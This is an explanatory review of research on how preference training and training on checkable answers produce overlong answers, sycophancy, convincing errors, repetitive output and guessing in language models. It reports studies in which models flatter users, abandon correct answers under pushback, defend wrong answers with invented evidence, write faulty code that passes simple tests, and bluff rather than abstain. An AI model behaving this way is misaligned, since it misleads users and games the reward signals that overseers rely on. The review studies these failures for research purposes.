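Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit, but Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that answers still get longer. They trained Pythia, a public model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's set of conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit post summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β led to longer answers, as the formula predicts.

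A DPO model has an implicit reward for every answer, β log(p/p₀), where p is the answer's probability after training and p₀ is its probability before. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between this reward and length for answers in the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward for answers the trained model wrote. They conclude that the length bias appears when the model goes outside its training data, so a test on the original pairs would not detect it.

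Some of that relation is arithmetic. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on text that the model writes, the average contribution of a token cannot be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher totals even if the model has no preference for length. The doubling in length is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the implicit reward.

Park and colleagues changed the objective by subtracting α × length from each answer's score. In DPO, this adds α times the difference in length to the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. If α = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the length term alone predicts, before training, a 62% chance that raters would prefer it. Length already accounts for part of the preference, so training changes the model less. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the term predicts 38%, and training changes the model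 more.

The length term brought answer lengths close to those of the starting model. Among models with the same average answer length, the new objective raised win rates by nearly 20% on the conversations and 15% on the summaries, as judged by GPT-4. On the conversations, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. With the length term, the win rate kept rising for two full passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. The researchers suspect that ordinary DPO learns length first because it is an easy feature, and then fails to learn the harder ones. They tested only one small model and one objective of this type, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or objectives.

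### Human and model judges

Many developers now use language models instead of people to compare answers, because the models are much cheaper. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to compare answers that a single model had written to three creative writing prompts. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large. The longer answers might have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with human judgements from Anthropic's conversation data.

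People in this dataset preferred longer answers too. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues define verbosity bias as the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

bias = P(disagrees | people chose the shorter) − P(disagrees | people chose the longer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The measure captures only the bias that a model adds to the human one, so a judge that copied every human choice, including those biased toward length, would score zero. In the earlier example, a judge that chose the longer answer 70% of the time instead of 60% would multiply its odds by about 4,800 instead of 58.

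The same bias distorts tests of finished models. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers. Its developers later added a statistical correction for the effect of length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the correction raised the test's agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on user votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Users may also favour longer answers, but evidently less than the judging model did.

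### When longer answers are better

A preference for length can be reasonable. Saito and colleagues note that judges should consider length, unlike attributes such as gender or race, because a longer answer may be more helpful. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes researchers' argument that longer answers win mostly because they contain more information. If so, some apparent length bias is a preference for information.

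Separating the effect of length from that of content requires answers that differ only in length. Saito and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded list over 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-4's preference for longer answers in other tests therefore can't be explained by length alone. On summaries, where brevity is part of the task, GPT-4 sometimes preferred shorter answers.

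The percentages in the preference data combine a preference for longer answers with a preference for better ones. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of real pairs, some of those answers were better, so the true bias toward length is smaller than in the example with two equally good answers. But a reward model that learns length instead of information will still reward padding, even if every rater had a good reason for every choice.

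### Reward models in 2026

Answers still grow longer in recent training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, against a reward model with the usual group-average algorithm. Average answer length on a standard chat test grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the rewards to counter this, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the model's score on the test still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require most of the extra length. The algorithm's loss formula can also lengthen answers, so the reward model may not be the only cause. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code written by language models, considers preference training a plausible reason why such code is often too long, but notes that nobody has tested this directly.

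Reward models have changed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested one from 2023 and four newer ones, most of them near the top of a public ranking. They used school mathematics questions, for which they could lengthen a correct answer without making it wrong. Each question had a correct answer and an incorrect one, both about 180 words long, and a wordier version of the correct answer, about 480 words long. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the shorter or the wordier version.

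All five failed this test. The older model was no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was the wordy one. Several of the newer models often preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one. Their training data had been selected to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. Because these models all learned from preference judgements but had opposite biases, we cannot predict whether a model's answers will be too long without also knowing how its developers chose the data.

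Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the reward models. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and computes the reward from that. The researchers averaged the states for wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to get a direction p of length one. They then replaced each state h with

h − (p · h)p

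which removes whatever part of the state lies along that direction. This requires no retraining.

The correction reduced the correlation between reward and length on a broad set of other prompts from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older model. In one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if that model had been penalising length too heavily. Average accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, the picks were right 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. This small gain shows that the correction did not make the picks less accurate. The method has limits, since some models seem to store length along several directions, and for open-ended prompts the researchers had to compute a new direction from similar prompts.

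### Side effects of removing length bias

A reward model usually has several biases, and removing one can strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a modern reward model and a penalty for length:

reward = r(x, y) − λ × tokens/100

The researchers compared penalty strengths of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the levels measured before training,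 so the penalty caused the changes.

The researchers' explanation is that phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" make answers longer. With λ = 8, ten tokens of hedging lower an answer's score by 0.8 points, enough to reduce its predicted chance of beating an otherwise equal answer from 50% to 31%. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. The length penalty therefore added to an existing bias. The explanation accounts for the higher confidence better than for the lower accuracy, which might also have fallen because shorter answers left less room to work something out. The experiment used only one small language model and one reward model.

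Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests of a reward model on a fixed set of answers can't detect this kind of failure. In a simplified version of their argument, the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. Removing length from the reward changes the average confidence and quality of the trained model's answers by

change in confidence = −ρ(length, confidence)/β

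change in quality = −ρ(length, quality)/β

where ρ is the correlation between the two features in the answers of the model before reward training. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, then removing the reward for length lowers quality by 0.5/β. If they tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, quality rises by the same amount. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in both cases, so the test gives the same result. Whether the correction helps depends on the model that goes into training, and one has to train it, or at least select among its answers, to find out.

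The same problem affects a published correction that adjusts each reward using the rewards of answers with similar lengths. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to many different prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four newer reward models penalised length after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had favoured or penalised it before. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another, but twelve found that the trained model improved overall, so the missing evidence does not mean that the corrections failed.

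### Length and uncertainty

Preference training is probably not the only reason for long answers. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) studied questions that a model can answer in a few words and found that four models were more uncertain when they gave longer answers. The paper calls this verbosity compensation and suggests that it begins with the first word. When a model has learned the answer, a word that carries the information is clearly the most probable. When it hasn't, the probability is spread more evenly across words, and a safe opening, such as a repetition of the question, may be the most probable. This leaves the sentence unfinished, so the model has to keep writing.

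This mechanism requires only a model that picks probable words, so it could operate even if raters had no preference for length. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for biased rewards, because it comes from a correlation and an inspection of word probabilities, not from an experiment that changed the training. Preference training could also contribute to the pattern, for instance if raters preferred a long, evasive answer to a short admission of ignorance. Measuring the same model before and after preference training, on questions it can and can't answer, would help to separate the two causes. Preference training should lengthen answers to both kinds of question, whereas uncertainty should lengthen mainly the answers to questions the model can't answer, even before preference training.

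## Flattery, persuasive errors and sameness from preference training, from 2022

Besides length, raters may like agreement with their views, a convincing tone and familiar wording for their own sake. If so, preference training should produce models that flatter users, make mistakes that are hard to spot, and give everyone much the same answer. Researchers have reported all three errors. The first, known as sycophancy, has the most evidence, but its cause is also the most disputed because some studies find it in models without preference training.

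### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

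All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked at what that feedback rewards. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's conversation data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which answer A's reward minus answer B's is Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters care about the feature. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

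The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

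The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The plain corrections gave no reasons, so part of the 95% may reflect a preference for fuller answers. The human raters had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so their mistakes show that they could be persuaded, but not that they wanted to hear they were right.

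Stronger optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model. As the number of responses grew, the selected ones were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model came to repeat such mistakes more often and give more biased feedback. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so the researchers concluded that earlier training had probably contributed.

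### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward model should increase agreement with false claims. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability q before reward training. In the best possible solution described earlier, this probability changes by

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

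where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model almost never agreed with the claim to begin with, q(1 − q) is close to zero and there is little to amplify. When the KL penalty is strong, the direction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

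An agreeing answer can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower reward than the corrections do on average. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer that correction 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its reward is about 0.09 below the average for the corrections. Mild reward training would then make the model correct users more often.

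Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many prompts containing a wrong suggestion, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This may explain the mixed results in the earlier study, since the overall effect depends on which prompts a test includes.

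Raters also have good reasons to prefer agreement when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's conversations, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

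The datasets differed most on false claims about morality or personal relationships. For these claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that such raters would reward agreement more because they may share the misconception in the prompt. The result fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions, their raters and the models that wrote the answers.

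### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally tested user approval as a reward when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

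The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a small change in reward weights could have a large effect. Suppose the reward is (1 − w) × main score + w × user feedback. An honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main score but two points lower on user feedback, so its total reward is higher by 1 − 3w. The honest answer leads by 0.1 when w = 0.3 and trails by 0.2 when w = 0.4. If the model initially gave both answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 would make it give the honest one 73% of the time with w = 0.3 and 12% of the time with w = 0.4. OpenAI did not disclose its reward weights, so nobody outside the company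 can tell whether they were close to a value where a small change would have had such an effect.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its pre-release tests. The update had good results on automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update. The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

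OpenAI changed several things at once and reversed them all together, so neither the update nor the rollback isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. The company had tested each change separately and found it beneficial, but it published no measurements of sycophancy before and after. A proper test would compare two training runs that differ only in the thumbs reward.

The trial with users is more informative because it shows that a more sycophantic model can win its users' approval, at least for a short time, as the approval explanation requires. The emergency fix also complicates that explanation, since OpenAI could counter much of the behaviour by changing the model's instructions without changing its parameters.

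User profiles can make a model more sycophantic without any training. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Sycophancy in base models

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found sycophancy in models that had not yet had preference training. Their prompts began with a user describing their background and views, then asked the model to choose a side on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. Large models usually sided with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither created nor removed the tendency. If this is right, imitation alone can produce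 sycophancy. Existing text may teach it because people often talk to others who share their views.

Other researchers got different results. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that base versions of Google's PaLM showed sycophancy from 62 billion parameters upwards, but that OpenAI's base models showed little or none when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test in 2023. One possible reason is that the earliest model Perez and colleagues tested was not a pure base model, because Anthropic's usual starting point for reinforcement learning had already learned to imitate a polite, helpful assistant.

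Yao and colleagues argue that the studies also measured different behaviours. They tested 13 open models from five families, at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how far the right answer led a wrong one in log probability, and how much of that lead disappeared when a user suggested the wrong answer. If a suggestion removes 2 points from one model's lead of 1, and 3 points from a post-trained model's lead of 5, only the first model changes its answer. Counting changed answers would therefore make the post-trained model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced it more.

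Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Next-word prediction plausibly explains this, since text is more likely to go on to confirm an answer attributed to an expert. Some of the effect comes from simply mentioning an option, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement.

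When the user objected without giving a reason, the three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and most of these models also abandoned some answers they held firmly. When the user objected by naming another option, the post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Imitation of ordinary text therefore seems to explain deference to a claim better than it explains giving in to an objection.

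The dispute continues even for claims in the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares five base models with their post-trained versions and reports that, in four of the five pairs, misleading cues changed the base model's answers only 0.2–4% as often as the post-trained model's.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

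If approval is the main cause, sycophancy should rise especially during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models with published intermediate versions. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after a rebuttal, shared a user's stated opinion, or gave overly validating or evasive personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers. On the opinion test, 50% would be neutral.

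| Test | Model | Base | Fine-tuned on example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
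| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On the advice test, most of the increase happened by the end of fine-tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as next-word prediction. The largest later increase, in OLMo 3's opinions, came in the final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage covers ordinary chat as well as checkable answers, so the checkable answers may not be the cause.

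These results don't rule out approval as a cause. Language models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so a new model that imitates those answers can pick up a habit that approval created in an older one. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the developers of the older models have not published their training recipes.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from preference training in a more controlled experiment, reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models could answer, and followed each correct answer with one of 11 short objections, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. In the table above, preference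 training raises the same model's score by only 3.3 points. The rebuttals in the table's test included arguments and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave in to most of them, which left less room for an increase.

Blank and colleagues traced the rise to which models wrote the answers. In half of the preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the answers, on the assumption that the larger model's would be better. But Qwen3-32B also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO trains a model to become more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, which seems to have made the model more sycophantic too.

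The researchers tested this by changing the data while keeping the DPO objective. When they trained only on the Qwen pairs, the model gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, it gave in 0.6% of the time, well below the starting rate. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the result.

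They also changed the objective while keeping the preferred answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, whereas six other objectives that contrast preferred with rejected answers increased it at least as much as DPO. The increase therefore depends on the contrast between answers as well as on which models write them. The choice of models also helps to explain why preference training slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose answers came from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues rewrote Tülu 3's preference data with the Qwen pair, sycophancy more than doubled.

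Only 11 examples in the training data, 0.004% of the total, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in wrongly. Preferred answers were no more agreeable than rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most related to sycophancy did not reduce it. Explaining sycophancy by a reward for agreement in the data would therefore have led to the wrong prediction here. The experiment covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so it doesn't rule out a larger role for human approval elsewhere.

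### Errors that are harder to detect

A model can also win approval by making its mistakes more convincing. Suppose it answers half of all questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It could raise its average approval from 60% to 70% by increasing its accuracy to 75%, or by keeping the same accuracy and getting raters to approve 60% of its wrong answers. A reward based only on approval is the same in both cases, so training will favour whichever change is easier to learn.

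Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in reading comprehension and programming. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model became better at convincing people that it was right but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18.3 points for programming.

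After training, the model defended wrong answers about a passage with invented or selectively chosen evidence, although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. Its arguments were also more consistent than before. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed the simple tests people wrote to check them. The comparison supports the approval explanation more directly than most studies of sycophancy do, because the researchers measured accuracy and approval separately and only approval improved.

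The size of the effect depends on how well people can check the answers. The participants might have caught more of the errors with more time, and convincing mistakes would have earned less reward if raters had checked answers better during training. Developers who use slow, expert review to test a model trained on quick judgements should therefore find errors the original raters missed.

### Loss of variety

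A chatbot asked several times for a joke about coffee may repeat the same one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this repetition to raters' preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process.

They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x)

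where r₀ is the answer's real usefulness, p₀ is its probability under the model before reward training, and α measures the preference for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the best possible solution gives

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r₀(x, y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the exponent 1 + α/β determines how strongly training favours the most common one. Without typicality bias, the exponent is 1 and training preserves the original variety.

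To estimate α, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. They obtained 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. If two equally good jokes start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, an α of 0.57 raises the more common joke to 65% when β = 1 and to 94% when β = 0.1.

Preference training could reduce variety even if raters had no typicality bias. If the reward model happened to score one joke slightly higher than others, training would amplify that difference until the language model repeated the joke, just as it turns a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. Under typicality bias, the repeated joke should be the one that was already most common in the base model, whereas random errors in the reward could favour any joke. Typicality bias also can't be the only preference involved. Every extra word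 lowers the probability of the whole answer, so this bias alone would make answers shorter.

Zhang and colleagues also found that preference-trained models could still produce much of the lost variety when prompted differently. For example, the user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The researchers reason that the most typical reply to this request is a varied list, whereas the most typical reply to the usual request is a single popular joke. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompts. They also tested the Tülu 3 family at successive training stages. After preference training, ordinary prompts produced about 24% of the base model's variety, and the new prompt produced about 67%.

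## Guessing, gamed tests and long reasoning from checkable answers, from 2024

From 2024, developers relied much more on training with checkable answers, which a program can mark right or wrong. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both learned to reason this way. A program that checks only whether an answer is correct gives no extra credit for flattery or padding, so this kind of training should avoid the errors that come from raters' tastes. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model can raise its average reward by guessing when it doesn't know, or by passing the check without doing the task. Reasoning models also write far more than earlier models, and researchers disagree about how much of the extra length the reward explains.

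### Why abstaining never wins

In the earlier example with a 60/40 split, guessing was better than abstaining when wrong answers weren't penalized. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any question and any state of knowledge, and use it to explain why models still guess after post-training.

They call a marking rule binary if every response scores either 0 or 1 and every abstention scores 0. The model is given the rule but not the right answers. If it has a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of which is right, their chances of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero.

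Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. On any test that gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, the model that guesses has the higher expected score, although it makes more errors. For example, the best guess at an unknown birthday earns at least 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A search engine doesn't change the argument, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

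### The marking rules of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, treat models that decline to answer. Eight came from two public leaderboards. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields.

Nine of the ten tests marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as markers, and these sometimes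 accept long wrong answers, which also rewards bluffing.

The survey is small, and Kalai and colleagues picked the tests for their influence. One of the leaderboards is part of a much larger collection that includes questions whose right answer is "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models, but it ranks models mainly by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help. They argue that if a model starts too many answers with "Certainly", developers can fix this with a single test, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. Abstaining, however, lowers its scores on nearly all of them.

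### From marking to training

A benchmark doesn't adjust a model's parameters, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of their research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The explanation therefore needs a link between how tests are marked and how models are trained. Developers may use benchmark scores to choose between training methods or versions of a model. They may also use the same binary marking rule as the reward during training. Only this second link makes guessing a consequence of the training objective.

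OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how an accuracy score can hide guessing. The table gives the percentage of questions in each category.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two percentage points higher on accuracy. Subtracting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. When the models answered, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

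OpenAI released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy, so the company can't have based that decision on benchmark scores alone. The two models differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, and the figures don't show which change in training produced the abstentions.

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 and o4-mini found that o1 hallucinated 16% of the time on a test about public figures, o3 33% and o4-mini 48%. But o3 also gave more right answers than o1, 59% compared with 47%, and OpenAI suggested that it made more claims overall, both right and wrong. A model that had become more willing to guess would be expected to show the same pattern. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer right answers than o1, so weaker knowledge probably explains some of its errors.

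### Refusal after reinforcement learning

Under the group-average rule for checkable answers, a binary reward could train a model not to abstain. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, abstaining once and guessing seven times. If exactly one guess is right, it gets a credit of +0.875, while the abstention and each wrong guess get −0.125. If no guess is right, all eight attempts get zero credit. With a 1/365 chance of success per guess, at least one of the seven guesses will be right about 2% of the time. With a 20% chance, this rises to about 79%. The pressure against abstaining should therefore come mostly from problems that the model sometimes gets right, and it will affect questions the model has almost no chance of getting right only if the habit of guessing carries over to them.

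In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that ordinary training on checkable answers could reduce models' refusal rate on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on questions with no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. Their prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

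The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. The reward was still 0 or 1, but on these problems only "I don't know" earned a 1. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary training and after the mixed training.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
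| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The three larger models also learned to refuse unanswerable factual questions, although they had trained only on mathematics. The smallest model hardly changed on the mathematics, even though its reward also favoured refusing. It may have refused too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce refusals.

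Each comparison is between versions of the same model, so it is better evidence than a comparison between commercial models, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the marking rule. Ordinary training gave no credit for abstaining, but it also contained no deliberately unanswerable problems, so the models may have learned that every problem has a solution. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems, and when two of the researchers checked a sample of 300, they judged only about 87% of the changes correct.

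The mixed training lowered accuracy on some ordinary tests. The three Qwen models scored 7 to 10 percentage points lower on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, though this test has only 40 problems. Their accuracy did not drop on a broader set of 500 problems.

A simple calculation suggests why hard problems might suffer more. Suppose a model judges that a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and that its best answer would be right with probability p if the problem has an answer. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so refusing pays when

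u > p/(1 + p)

If p is 0.9, the model should refuse only when u is above 47%. If p is 0.2, the threshold falls to 17%, so a modest suspicion that a hard problem is missing something is enough to make refusing worthwhile. But a model that could recognise unanswerable problems perfectly would still gain by guessing on every hard problem that has an answer. The mixed training rewards the model for noticing that a question is faulty, which is different from admitting that it doesn't know the answer.

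### Penalties for wrong answers

To make admitting ignorance worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (as in the earlier example) and 9 points for 90%. The September 2025 version of the paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its formula. Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

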